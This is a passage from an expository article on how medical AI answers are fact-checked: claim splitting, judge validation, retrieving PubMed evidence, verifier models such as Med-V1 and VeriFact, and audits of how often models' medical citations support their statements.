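The system splits each answer into claims with GPT-5.1, restores missing conditions and comparisons, and removes irrelevant or repeated claims. Two doctors checked 469 of the resulting claims and found about 96% faithful to the original sentence and 96% complete. One incomplete claim kept the warning of a possible higher risk of lymphoma but dropped the estimate (a hazard ratio of 2.64, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 7.51).

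The judge labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported, where the last label means that the review does neither. Contradictions carry an extra penalty:

precision = (share supported) × (1 − share contradicted)

If the review contradicts 2 of the 10 claims in the earlier example and does not address another 2, precision is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Recall is the share of facts in the review's conclusions that the agent's answer covers.

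To validate the judge, two doctors labeled 129 claims for precision and 119 facts for recall, spending about six minutes on each, and a third settled their disagreements. The kappa between the two doctors was 0.52 for precision and 0.66 for recall. GPT-5.4 mini's average kappa with them was 0.51 and 0.70, so it agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. The model's figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the best of many prompts and settings. The chosen setting had a macro-F1 of 0.84 against the final precision labels, but another setting of the same model had only 0.57.

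With the filter on, the best agent in the main test was OpenAI's o3-deep-research, with an average F1 of 0.337. In a later round with 185 reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411, with a precision of 0.440 and a recall of 0.450. Claude Opus 5.5 covered slightly more of the reference facts, with a recall of 0.481, but its precision of 0.264 brought its F1 down to 0.312. The reviews' own conclusions scored 0.95 on a sample of 100 reviews, but that test is easy because the judge checks claims against the abstract, which contains those conclusions.

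Precision is low partly because the answers are long. GPT-5.1 made about 53 claims per answer, while the authors' conclusions contain 10 or 11 facts on average. The judge also labels a correct detail as not supported if it appears only in the review's full text.

Contradictions are more worrying, and 45–84% of answers contained at least one, depending on the agent and its tools. One agent reported that early surgery for bleeding in the brain did not improve survival, while the review concluded that surgery may reduce deaths. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians that the researchers tested without the filter, contradicted the review in 51% of its answers.

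These percentages also depend on length, because an answer with more claims has more chances to contain a contradiction. With the filter on, 45% of answers from DR Tulu, a small open agent, contained a contradiction, the lowest share, compared with 81% of GPT-5.1's. But the review contradicted 5.3% of DR Tulu's individual claims and 4.5% of GPT-5.1's.

### Claims without a source

A reference-free judge returns a verdict on every claim because it needs only the claim as input. A judge that uses sources leaves a claim unchecked when the sources do not address it, or when the search misses an article that does.

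Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with Google search results, which supported 176, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. Precision is 55% if the undecided claims count as errors and 95% if they are excluded. Because contradictions were so rare, their metric, VeriScore, merges them with the undecided claims under the label "unsupported". The search results contradicted only 9 of the 144 claims this label would cover, so it does not mean "false".

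How gaps are treated can also determine how systems compare. The table shows the labels from the Cochrane benchmark with the filter on. The last column leaves out the claims that the review neither supports nor contradicts.

| System | Supported | Neither | Contradicted | Supported, gaps excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-deep-research | 48.7% | 44.4% | 6.9% | 88% |
| o3-deep-research | 45.0% | 48.7% | 6.3% | 88% |
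| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.1% | 59.5% | 4.5% | 89% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.7% | 65.8% | 4.5% | 87% |

The first and last of the four systems are 19 percentage points apart when gaps count as errors, but all four are almost level otherwise.

Suppose the sources settle a share c of the claims and support a share p of those, and that the supported claims are true and the other settled claims are false. If a share t of the unsettled claims is true, the answer's accuracy is cp + (1 − c)t. Excluding the unsettled claims gives a score of p, which is right only if they are true as often as the settled ones. Counting them as errors gives cp, which is right only if they are all false. In the example with 10 claims, c is 0.8 and p is 0.75, so the accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

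Leaving unsettled claims out of a system's score makes the score too high if most of those claims are wrong. FAITH, the knowledge-graph checker, has this problem when it leaves an invented drug out of its average. Models also tend to make more errors on obscure subjects, where sources are harder to find. In Min and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known.

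Counting gaps as errors punishes true statements when the source is narrow or incomplete. Of the claims MedScore extracted from the Reddit answers, the doctors' original replies supported 93%, but the medical articles and textbooks supported only 63%. The difference doesn't cleanly measure unfair penalties, because some of the 93% are remarks about the patient that no textbook would contain. Huang and colleagues found that the judge rejected true claims mainly because the search had supplied no relevant passage. Counting gaps as errors would also penalize a system for sound practical advice if nobody had published a study of it.

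The stricter rule is reasonable when the source should mention the fact if it were true. Min and colleagues' annotators rejected a claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned it. Similarly, if a drug is missing from a complete list of a patient's medications, it is reasonable to reject a claim that the patient takes it. But a claim about a treatment shouldn't be rejected just because a single abstract doesn't mention it, since the abstract omits most of what doctors know about the treatment.

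A developer could pass the unsettled claims to a reference-free judge, but many of them are probably rarely stated facts, which such judges are worst at checking. It is safer to report the shares of supported, contradicted and unsettled claims separately, as Jafari and colleagues do, and to have a clinician check any unsettled claim that could change a patient's treatment.

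## Finding the right article to check against

In most experiments so far, researchers gave the judge the right document. Outside a benchmark, an answer may cite nothing or cite an article on another subject, so a person or a program has to search for evidence. If the search returns the wrong articles, the judge can do worse than it would from its own knowledge.

### From a claim to an article

A program or a language model turns the claim into a search query, a search engine ranks the matching documents, and the system chooses which passages to show the verifier.

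The simplest query is the claim itself, but this works badly on PubMed, which by default looks for articles that match every term. One misspelled or unusual word can leave no results. A language model can pick out a few key terms instead, but its query may be based on a mistaken assumption. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about each case before it wrote a query. The model suspected parvovirus B19 in one sick child, and the search found nothing on ehrlichiosis, the infection the child had.

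*Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (Vladika and Matthes, 2024) compares two ways of ranking documents against a claim. Keyword ranking counts the words a claim and a document share, giving rare words more weight. Semantic search turns both texts into lists of numbers and looks for the closest match in meaning, so it can find an article that uses a different name for the same disease. But it can also return an article on a similar but different subject. For a true claim about the protein TMEM27, semantic search returned an article about TMEM2, and the verifier rejected the claim. For a false claim that capsaicin patches help with neck pain, keyword ranking found a trial on neck pain. Semantic search found trials on nerve pain after shingles, and the verifier accepted the claim.

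Giving the verifier more passages raises the chance of including the right one, but it also adds irrelevant text. In the study by Kim and colleagues, medical experts examined the top 16 passages that a standard medical search returned for each of 200 patient and exam questions. Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. Searching for a claim may be easier than searching for the answer to a question, because the claim already includes the drug or diagnosis.

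### One hundred claims, four ways to check them

The usual test for this kind of search is SciFact, a set of 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts introduced in *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Annotators took sentences in which one article cites another and rewrote them as standalone claims, without seeing the cited abstract. An expert also wrote negated versions of some claims. Other annotators then labelled whether the cited abstract supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, so the label doesn't show whether the claim is true overall.

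In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, Saqlain (2026) gave 100 of these claims to two small Gemini models under four conditions. (A PMID is an article's identification number in PubMed.) In the first condition, the models had only their own knowledge. In the second, a program removed common words from the claim, searched PubMed once with the remaining words, and showed the models the top five abstracts. In the third, the models wrote their own queries and could search up to four times. In the fourth, they received the abstracts that SciFact's annotators had used.

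| Material given to the model | Accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Accuracy, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Correct abstract found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 59% | – |
| One automatic search | 53% | 49% | 6% |
| The model's own searches | 62% | 62% | 19–20% |
| The correct abstracts | 86% | 79% | Supplied |

The last column covers the 64 claims that an abstract supports or contradicts. The models' own queries were short, such as "chenodeoxycholic acid energy expenditure", and found the correct abstract three times as often as the automatic search. But the models rarely used all the searches they were allowed. They averaged 1.4 and 1.7 per claim and often answered after the first.

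The differences among the first three conditions were not statistically significant. With 100 claims, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test cannot show that searching beat the models' own knowledge, or that one automatic search was worse. Both models were more accurate with the correct abstracts than with their own searches, and these differences were statistically significant.

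The accuracy figures also don't show a large change in the verdicts. The correct verdict for the other 36 claims was "not enough information". Without sources, the models gave that verdict for only 4 and 9 of the 100 claims. After one automatic search, they gave it for 59 and 70. The counts below follow from Saqlain's percentages, with the older model first.

| Material given to the model | Right on the 64 claims with evidence | Right on the 36 without |
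|---|---|---|
| None | 53 and 53 | 2 and 6 |
| One automatic search | 27 and 20 | 26 and 29 |
| The model's own searches | 50 and 47 | 12 and 15 |
| The correct abstracts | 58 and 48 | 28 and 31 |

On claims with evidence, the automatic search cut the number of correct verdicts by half or more. It also reduced reversals, where a model calls a supported claim contradicted or a contradicted claim supported, from 9 to 4 for the older model and from 8 to 3 for the newer one. The irrelevant abstracts mostly made the models decline to answer, which is safer than a confident error but leaves a clinician with little to use.

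Saqlain concludes that finding the right article is the main bottleneck, and that the models reason well once they have it. The second table makes this less certain. Accuracy rose by 24 and 17 points when the models were given the correct abstracts instead of doing their own searches, but 16 points of each gain came from the 36 claims labeled "not enough information". A model that searches all of PubMed may settle such a claim with an article other than the cited one, and its verdict is then marked wrong even though it could be right. On claims with evidence, the newer model did slightly better from its own knowledge than with the correct abstracts.

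Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *SciFact-Open*, searched 500,000 abstracts for evidence on 279 SciFact claims. The original dataset had 209 pairs of a claim and an abstract with evidence on it, and the search added 251. Of the 81 claims with at least two such abstracts, 16 had both supporting and contradicting evidence. For example, most abstracts contradicted the claim that alcohol lowers cancer risk, but one suggested a lower risk of thyroid cancer. An abstract other than the "correct" one can therefore still help check a claim, so the 19–20% in Saqlain's test understates how often the models found something useful.

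The larger collection still made the task harder. The F1 score of the best older verifier that Wadden and colleagues tested fell from 72.5% on the original abstracts to 52.4% on the larger collection.

### Real identifiers, wrong articles

Saqlain checked whether the identifiers that the two models had cited from memory could replace a search. Of the 335 identifiers, 327 belonged to real PubMed records, so checking only that the records exist would have passed nearly all of them. None matched SciFact's cited abstracts, however, and one model cited an article called "The proper eyeglasses for children" for a claim about immune signaling proteins. A language model from another family, given each claim and the cited article's title and abstract, judged only 3 of the 327 relevant.

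The relevance judge did well on a small set of controls, accepting 21 of 25 correct abstracts and none of 25 mismatched ones. By the same standard, 67% of the articles that the models cited after their own searches were relevant.

PubMed identifiers are serial numbers, so most invented ones in the right range belong to some article, whereas an invented web address usually leads nowhere. This probably explains why so many of the recalled identifiers existed. A system that relied on recalled identifiers would have almost no relevant articles to check claims against.

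An irrelevant citation can also be a weak sign that the statement itself is wrong. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, 94.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's statements were factual when they cited a relevant passage, compared with 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Rejecting every statement with an irrelevant citation would therefore mostly reject correct ones.

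### Where PubMed helps and where it distracts

PubMed is the right place to check some claims but not others. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) tested this on 1,752 claims from CARE-XAI, a collection of 17,803 claims from five datasets. Their system rewrote each claim as a PubMed query, ranked the results with a second model and passed the highest-ranked abstracts to the verifier.

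Three language models that gave only a verdict had an average macro-F1 of 0.331 with the claim alone, 0.343 with the retrieved abstracts and 0.648 with the datasets' own evidence. Small classifiers that the researchers had trained on similar claims scored 0.547, 0.386 and 0.692 in the same three conditions. The datasets' own evidence helped both kinds of verifier a great deal, but the retrieved abstracts barely helped the language models and made the classifiers much worse.

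To measure how much of the possible benefit a search delivers, Deka and Singh introduced a score called Bio-GRACE. It uses the probability that a classifier gives to the right verdict with the claim alone (p_C), with the retrieved abstracts (p_R) and with the dataset's own evidence (p_G):

recovery = (p_R − p_C) / (p_G − p_C)

If the probability is 40% with the claim alone and 80% with the right evidence, a search that raises it to 60% provides half the benefit and scores 0.5. A search that lowers it to 20% scores −0.5. The final score is the average of these values, each limited to between −1 and 1, over the claims for which the right evidence helped.

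In the table, "corrected" is the share of the classifiers' verdicts that changed from wrong to right after the search, and "spoiled" is the share that changed from right to wrong. The last column gives macro-F1 for the language models, first without the search and then with it.

| Dataset | Recovery | Corrected | Spoiled | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.68 | 29% | 6% | 0.12 → 0.50 |
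| SciFact | 0.44 | 21% | 11% | 0.29 → 0.49 |
| HealthVer | −0.03 | 16% | 28% | 0.45 → 0.41 |
| HealthFC | −0.22 | 22% | 39% | 0.34 → 0.47 |
| PUBHEALTH | −0.38 | 11% | 31% | 0.26 → 0.22 |

PubMedQA and SciFact take their claims from research articles, so PubMed is a natural place to check them, but PUBHEALTH includes news stories and rumors. One of its claims was that a "Deep State" plot caused the crash of a train carrying members of Congress. A language model rejected this claim without a reference, but when given PubMed abstracts, it answered that they did not address the claim.

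The recovery score describes the classifiers better than it describes the language models. On HealthFC, a set of everyday health questions, the score is negative, even though the language models improved. The study also reports that the search never found the original article for a SciFact claim, which is hard to reconcile with the gains on that dataset. That result may come from mismatched article identifiers, since SciFact takes its identifiers from a different index, Semantic Scholar.

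Better queries can make PubMed useful even for everyday claims. *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (Wang, Ma and Ni, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on claims from SciFact and HealthFC.

| Method | Accuracy, SciFact | Accuracy, HealthFC |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.5% | 60.9% |
| Fixed semantic search of PubMed | 78.5% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.2 writes its own PubMed queries | 78.0% | 71.0% |

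The fixed search helped on research claims and hurt on everyday ones, while letting the model write its own queries raised accuracy by at least 10 points on both. But Wang and colleagues left out all claims labeled "not enough information", so a model lost a point whenever it declined to decide. Without a search, GPT-5.2 had 84% precision on SciFact but only 65% recall, which suggests that it declined often. Some of the gain may therefore come from declining less often. This could also explain why Saqlain's models, which almost never declined without sources, gained nothing from searching on the claims that had evidence.

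### The same text against different sources

Vladika and Matthes tested one small verifier with evidence from different sources. Its F1 scores on HealthFC's everyday claims were higher with Wikipedia (73–77%) than with PubMed (70–72%). But 202 of the 327 claims were true, so a verifier that accepted every claim would score 76%. Balanced accuracy, calculated from their figures, is therefore more informative.

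| Evidence given to the verifier | SciFact | HealthFC |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed, keyword ranking | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| PubMed, semantic search | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, semantic search | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Evidence chosen by the annotators | 0.70 | 0.75 |

On SciFact, the verifier did almost as well with evidence found by keyword ranking over PubMed as with the annotators' evidence. On HealthFC, it performed close to chance with both kinds of PubMed search and only a little better with Wikipedia. The verifier is old, and a current language model would probably do better with the same passages.

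One HealthFC example shows that finding the right article is not always enough. For the false claim that regular vitamin C prevents colds, the system found a Cochrane review on PubMed but selected a sentence about the length and severity of colds, and the verifier accepted the claim. From Wikipedia, the system selected a sentence saying that, according to the latest Cochrane review, vitamin C does not prevent colds, and the verifier rejected the claim.

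A search can also succeed in a test for a reason that would not apply in practice. On SciFact, F1 was 82.7% with evidence from Google and 82.8% with the annotators' evidence. However, Vladika and Matthes found that Google often returned the exact sentence a claim came from, which it could not do for a new claim in a chatbot's answer.

The choice of source also changes the scores of whole answers. In *FActBench*, Afzal, Vladika and Matthes (2025) split medical texts written by six language models into claims and checked them in two ways. One check used Wikipedia alone. The other used the document supplied for the task, then rechecked any failed claims against Wikipedia. Annotators with medical backgrounds used both sources to estimate the accuracy of 20 texts per task.

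| Text | Wikipedia alone | Document, then Wikipedia | Medical annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research articles | 55% | 97% | 84% |
| Summaries for the public | 53% | 98% | 89% |
| Answers written from supplied extracts | 38% | 100% | 87% |
| Answers written from memory | 71% | 88% | 63% |

Checking against Wikipedia alone made the summaries look half wrong, presumably because an encyclopedia does not cover the detailed results of most studies. When the language model judge had the document, it was too lenient. When Afzal and colleagues also required a second, smaller verifier to agree, the scores for the first three kinds of text came within about four points of the annotators'. For answers written from memory, the combined check gave a score of only 31%, and checking against Wikipedia alone came closest to the annotators' score.

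The checks probably differed in more than their source. For GPT-4o mini's answers from extracts, the judge accepted 25% of claims against the extracts and 19% against Wikipedia alone, but 97% when it used one after the other. If it had applied the same standard throughout, the combined score could not have exceeded 45%. Part of the increase must come from how the system searched Wikipedia or judged the results.

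### How good the search has to be

Suppose a search finds the right article for a share r of claims. Let g be the judge's accuracy with the right article, b its accuracy with the wrong ones and m its accuracy from its own knowledge. With the search, its accuracy is rg + (1 − r)b. If g is higher than both m and b, searching beats the judge's own knowledge only when

r > (m − b) / (g − b)

In Saqlain's test, the older model judged 83% of the 64 claims with evidence correctly from its own knowledge and 91% with the correct abstracts. When the automatic search missed the correct abstract, the model was right on only 38%. To be worth using, the search would have had to find the correct abstract for about 85% of claims, but it found 6%. When the model wrote its own queries, its accuracy after a miss was about 75%, partly because it found other useful articles. That lowers the threshold to about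 50%, but these queries found the correct abstract for only 19% of claims. This calculation assumes that the claims with findable articles are no easier than the rest, and it doesn't count correct answers of "not enough information".

The threshold falls when the judge is less accurate without a reference. If the same model judged only half of the claims correctly on its own, an automatic search would help once it found the right article for about 22% of them. Accuracy that low is more likely for claims about a recent trial than for textbook facts. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern when models answered questions instead of judging answers. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on published clinical cases by 5 points, but it helped a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, gain 8 points at naming the most likely diagnosis in real dermatology cases.

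Developers can also reduce the harm from a failed search. Kim and colleagues rewrote the queries and removed passages that a trained filter judged irrelevant, which cut GPT-5.4's loss from 5 points to 1. Deka and Singh simulated a system that searched PubMed only for claims from PubMedQA and SciFact. The language models' macro-F1 rose to 0.381, from 0.343 when the system searched for every claim, but they had picked those two datasets using results from the same test. A working system would have to decide from the claim alone whether PubMed is likely to contain the answer.

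## Deciding whether an article supports a claim

After a search finds the right article, a verifier still has to decide whether it supports the claim. Both models in Saqlain's test gave wrong verdicts on some claims even when they had the correct abstracts. Verifiers misread articles, but people also disagree about what counts as support, so some verdicts counted as errors are open to dispute.

### From entailment models to language models

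The older approach treats the task as entailment. A text entails a claim if someone who accepts the text would conclude that the claim is true. An entailment model takes the text and the claim together and returns probabilities for support, contradiction and not enough information. Systems for scientific claims usually pick out the relevant sentences of an abstract first. These models are small and fast, but they are trained on pairs labeled by experts, which are expensive to collect in medicine.

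A large language model can do the same job when given a prompt that defines the verdicts. A third option is to fine-tune a small language model, which means training it further on many examples of claims, articles and verdicts.

*FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared older methods of scoring summaries with prompted language models. GPT-4 and two small open models, Llama-2 and Alpaca, each rewrote 115 abstracts of medical trials in plain language. Two senior medical students rated the 345 summaries from 1 (missing) to 4 (accurate) for how each described the patients, the treatment, the comparison, the outcomes and the findings. The table shows how well each method's scores matched the students' average ratings.

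| Method | Rank correlation with the students |
|---|---|
| DAE, which tests pairs of linked words for entailment | 0.22 |
| AlignScore, which matches each sentence to part of the abstract | 0.35 |
| QuestEval, which compares the two texts by asking questions about them | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, given instructions like the students' | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, after first extracting the patients, treatment, comparison, outcomes and results | 0.63 |
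| Llama-2 and Mistral, small open models with the same instructions as GPT-4 | Below 0.10 |

Prompting worked only with a strong model, and even GPT-4 often gave high scores to summaries that the students had marked down. GPT-4 also had an advantage over the older methods because it rated the same qualities as the students, while those methods produced one overall score.

### Partial support, different patients and causes

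Many claims are only partly supported. Med-V1, a small verifier that Jin and colleagues built at the US National Library of Medicine, was tested on a claim that four treatments reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. The article paired with the claim covers only two of them. Med-V1 rated the article as partially agreeing with the claim, but the dataset's label was neutral.

Counting partial support as support can change a result more than the choice of model does. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 3,342 real citations by DeepSeek-V4, a recent open model, in answers to biomedical research questions. A language model read each article's title and abstract and found full support for the claim in 41.2% of cases and partial support in 45.8%. DeepSeek's citations are therefore 41% reliable if only full support counts, or 87% if partial support counts too. For another open model, Qwen3.6,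 the figures are 30% and 80%.

A mismatch in patients, treatments or doses is harder to notice, because the article seems to be about the right subject. Under Med-V1's instructions, a pair scores 0, for neutral, if the article and the claim differ in their subjects, interventions or measurements. A trial of 40 mg of a drug would then neither support nor contradict a claim about 10 mg. But almost every general claim differs somewhat from the study behind it. A verifier that applied the rule literally would not accept a trial in men over 60 as support for any claim about adults, while a looser one might accept a heart surgery trial as evidence about liver transplantation.

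The comparison group matters just as much. Joseph and colleagues used one study that compared general advice on healthy eating with personalized advice, which for some participants included a test for a gene linked to heart health. GPT-4's summary left out the general-advice group and compared people with the gene to people without it, so a reader could not learn the study's actual result from it.

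Verifiers also need to distinguish an association from a cause. Suppose a study that follows coffee drinkers for ten years finds fewer cases of a disease among them, and an answer cites it for the claim that coffee prevents the disease. A fair score for this study on Med-V1's scale is +1, which means indirect or tentative support. But when Jin and colleagues merge the five scores into three verdicts, +1 becomes "support", which no longer shows that the evidence is indirect. Med-V1 wrongly passed the claim that febrile seizures (fits caused by fever) lower the threshold for developing epilepsy, even though its explanation included the caveat that the article did not directly confirm this.

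Summaries can present a study's aim as its result. An abstract in the Joseph and colleagues collection described a study to determine whether raloxifene protects the bones of rats prone to diabetes. In Llama-2's summary, this became the claim that raloxifene is a medicine that can help prevent diabetes from weakening bones. The claim's words closely match the abstract's, so a verifier that relies on similar wording could easily pass it.

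### Training a small verifier

To build training data for Med-V1, Jin and colleagues sampled a million PubMed articles. For each one, GPT-4o mini wrote one claim that the abstract would support and another that it would contradict. A search program found ten related articles per claim, which gave about 20 million claim-article pairs, and GPT-4o mini scored each pair from −2 to +2. When a claim's articles received a mixture of verdicts, two stronger models also scored its pairs.

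The team kept a pair if at least two of the three models gave the same score and the third was no more than one point away. For example, they scored a pair with +1, +1 and 0 as +1, but discarded any pair with +2, +2 and 0. About 1.5 million pairs remained, of which 38% were in agreement, 36% neutral and 25% in contradiction. The filter removed the pairs on which the models disagreed most, which probably included many of the hard cases.

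Two models with three billion parameters, one based on Llama 3.2 and the other on Qwen 2.5, first learned to reproduce the explanations and scores. They then practiced on the same data with a reward for each answer:

reward = 0.5 × (2 − |predicted score − correct score|)

An exact match scores 1, a miss by one point scores 0.5, and mistaking strong contradiction for strong support scores −1. This second stage raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the improvement came from the first stage.

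The researchers tested the models on 14,274 pairs from five datasets, none of which they had used for training.

| Test set | Origin of the claims | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Sentences that cite research articles | 340 |
| HealthVer | Health claims from everyday life | 903 |
| MedAESQA | Statements in language models' answers, with PubMed citations | 9,106 |
| PubMedQA-Fact | Research questions, rewritten as claims | 500 |
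| BioASQ-Fact | Experts' yes/no questions, rewritten as claims | 3,425 |

The two versions of Med-V1 had average accuracies of 0.728 and 0.732, with each dataset weighted equally. Their base models scored 0.511 and 0.515, and much larger models, including GPT-5, scored between 0.717 and 0.736. A hospital or journal could therefore run a small verifier on its own computers and lose little accuracy on tests like these.

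However, models as different as Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5 all score about the same, which is suspicious. Jin and colleagues suggest that ambiguous claims and faulty labels partly explain this. If so, a better verifier might not score higher.

### How well people agree

To check the training labels, three annotators with biomedical training scored 100 of the pairs independently, using only titles and abstracts. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on one score for each pair.

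| Scores compared with the agreed score | Five-point scale | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 54 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| Annotator 2 | 57 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Annotator 3 | 69 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Panel of language models | 74 of 100 | 87 of 100 |

When choosing among three verdicts, a trained person working alone matched the agreed label about as often as Med-V1 matches the labels in its tests. The two figures come from different items, so they are not strictly comparable. The annotators also had some advantages, since they helped decide the agreed scores and worked on pairs that had survived the filter. They still disagreed often enough to suggest that an accuracy well above 0.8 on such data may mean only that a verifier has learned one group's labeling habits.

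The team's error analysis points the same way. Two reviewers examined 100 wrong verdicts from each version of Med-V1, 20 per dataset.

| Reason for the mismatch | Llama version | Qwen version |
|---|---|---|
| Med-V1's verdict was also acceptable | 62 | 65 |
| The claim was vague or faulty | 6 | 6 |
| Med-V1 misread the article or got a fact wrong | 10 | 9 |
| Med-V1's conclusion did not follow from its reasoning | 22 | 20 |

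One disputed label concerned the claim that software exists for automatically analyzing FISH images, which show where particular genes lie on chromosomes. The dataset's label was "support", but the article was about creating such images and did not discuss analyzing them.

If only 32% of the Llama version's errors were real, its accuracy would be 1 − 0.272 × 0.32, or about 0.91 instead of 0.73. That estimate is too high, because the reviewers could see Med-V1's explanation, which may have persuaded them, and they did not look for cases where Med-V1 had matched a faulty label. The sample also included the same number of errors from each dataset, regardless of how many there were. Still, a difference of one or two points between verifiers on these tests is weak evidence that one is better.

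### Checking statements against patient records

Clinicians disagree in a similar way about patient records. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) present the system that checks accounts of hospital stays. They took two accounts for each of 100 patients, one by a clinician and one by a language model, and split them into 13,290 statements. Three clinicians marked each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record. The labeling took 1,618 hours in total.

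For each statement, VeriFact retrieves up to 50 facts from the patient's record and uses Llama 3.1 70B to assign one of the same three verdicts. In one example, according to the account, doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. The notes showed that the intubation was for a procedure, and VeriFact marked the statement as not supported. The record included both the intubation and the worsening septic shock, so the only error was the causal link.

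VeriFact's best settings matched the clinicians' majority verdict on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of shorter claims in accounts written by a language model. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% and 88.5%, respectively. Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact may check facts better than the average clinician. The comparison is uneven because they compared VeriFact with the majority verdict, which is more stable than a single clinician's, and picked its best results from many settings.

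High overall agreement also hides disagreement on the difficult cases, because most statements were supported. Where at least one clinician chose "not supported", agreement was only 31–34%. If two of three clinicians agree and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees, which is 33%. So the clinicians were seldom unanimous that a statement lacked support, and unsupported statements are the ones a verifier is supposed to find.

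VeriFact often confused "not supported" with "not addressed". Merging the two labels raised its agreement with the final labels by 10–15 percentage points on clinician-written accounts. But a doctor reading a merged verdict cannot tell whether a statement conflicts with the record or is only missing from it. VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true. If a doctor corrects a misdiagnosis in a later note, the earlier note remains and can still "support" the error.

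### How often medical citations hold up

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, the best-known audit of citations in medical answers. It covers seven language models, 800 questions and about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, 50–90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support.

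An earlier version from the same team, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), describes the method. GPT-4 writes a question based on a medical web page, and the model under test answers it and provides links. GPT-4 then splits the answer into statements and compares every statement with every linked page. A statement counts as supported if at least one page backs it, even if the model cited that page for a different sentence.

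Three doctors checked 284 of GPT-4's verdicts in the earlier version. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time. It agreed with individual doctors about 85% of the time, which is a fairer figure to compare with the doctors' average agreement with one another, also 85%. In a separate check, doctors confirmed 105 of 110 verdicts of "unsupported", which suggests that few of the reported failures are false alarms.

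The models in the earlier version date from January 2024.

| Model | Links that worked | Statements supported | Responses fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Web search made a large difference, but GPT-4 with search gave no sources in more than 20% of its responses. If those responses were of average length, they contained most of its unsupported statements, and sources supported about 87% of the statements in the remaining responses. Much of the problem was therefore missing citations, which readers can notice more easily than misleading ones.

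Jin and colleagues used Med-V1 to compare GPT-4o with its 2025 successor, GPT-5. Both models answered 40 medical questions under seven instructions about how to cite, five of which were standard reference styles. GPT-5's individual citations were hardly more reliable. Among citations that matched a PubMed article, 45–53% of GPT-5's did not support the claim, compared with 43–56% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 did produce more supported claims, because it made far more claims per answer (19–36, compared with 5–7).

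The citation style mattered more than the model. When the models had to give PubMed identifiers, every identifier belonged to a real article, but 96% of GPT-4o's citations and 86% of GPT-5's did not support the claim. Saqlain found the same pattern in identifiers that models recalled from memory. For one claim about skin moisturizers, GPT-5 gave the identifier of an article on imaging in keyhole surgery. These rates depend on Med-V1, which was about 75% accurate on this kind of citation and used only titles and abstracts.

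A more recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), examined a more widely seen product, Google's AI Overviews, which are the generated answers that appear above search results. In September 2026, the team sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and collected the overviews. They used HallOumi, an open verifier, to compare 12,175 statements with the pages they cited. After correcting for the verifier's errors, they estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of the statements. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that advice.

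The correction was needed because HallOumi was too strict. It agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements the coders found support that HallOumi had missed. The result doesn't show that Google's system is worse than GPT-4 with search was in 2024, because the questions and verifiers differ. In the earlier SourceCheckup study, the share of fully supported responses from GPT-4 with search fell from nearly 80% on questions based on Mayo Clinic pages to about 30% on questions from Reddit. Like the Reddit questions, HealthBench questions are often long and conversational.

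Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against physicians' criteria and found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its cited sources supported it. Checking citations therefore cannot replace checking the facts, but it does show whether a reader could verify an answer by following its links.

Models can make this check easier by quoting the passage they rely on, since a program can match the text to confirm that the quotation appears in the source. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to about 98% of their clinical claims, compared with 60% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But an exact quotation can come from a study of different patients, so a verifier still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

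### What abstracts leave out

Most of these verifiers read only abstracts, which are free and short. Relying on abstracts is a particular problem for claims about harm. Bernal-Delgado and Fisher (2008), in *Abstracts in high profile journals often fail to report harm*, examined 363 randomized trials published in leading medical journals in 2003. Of the 243 articles that reported harm in the main text, only 130 (53.5%) mentioned it in the abstract. Even when the harm was statistically significant, 13 of 54 abstracts left it out.

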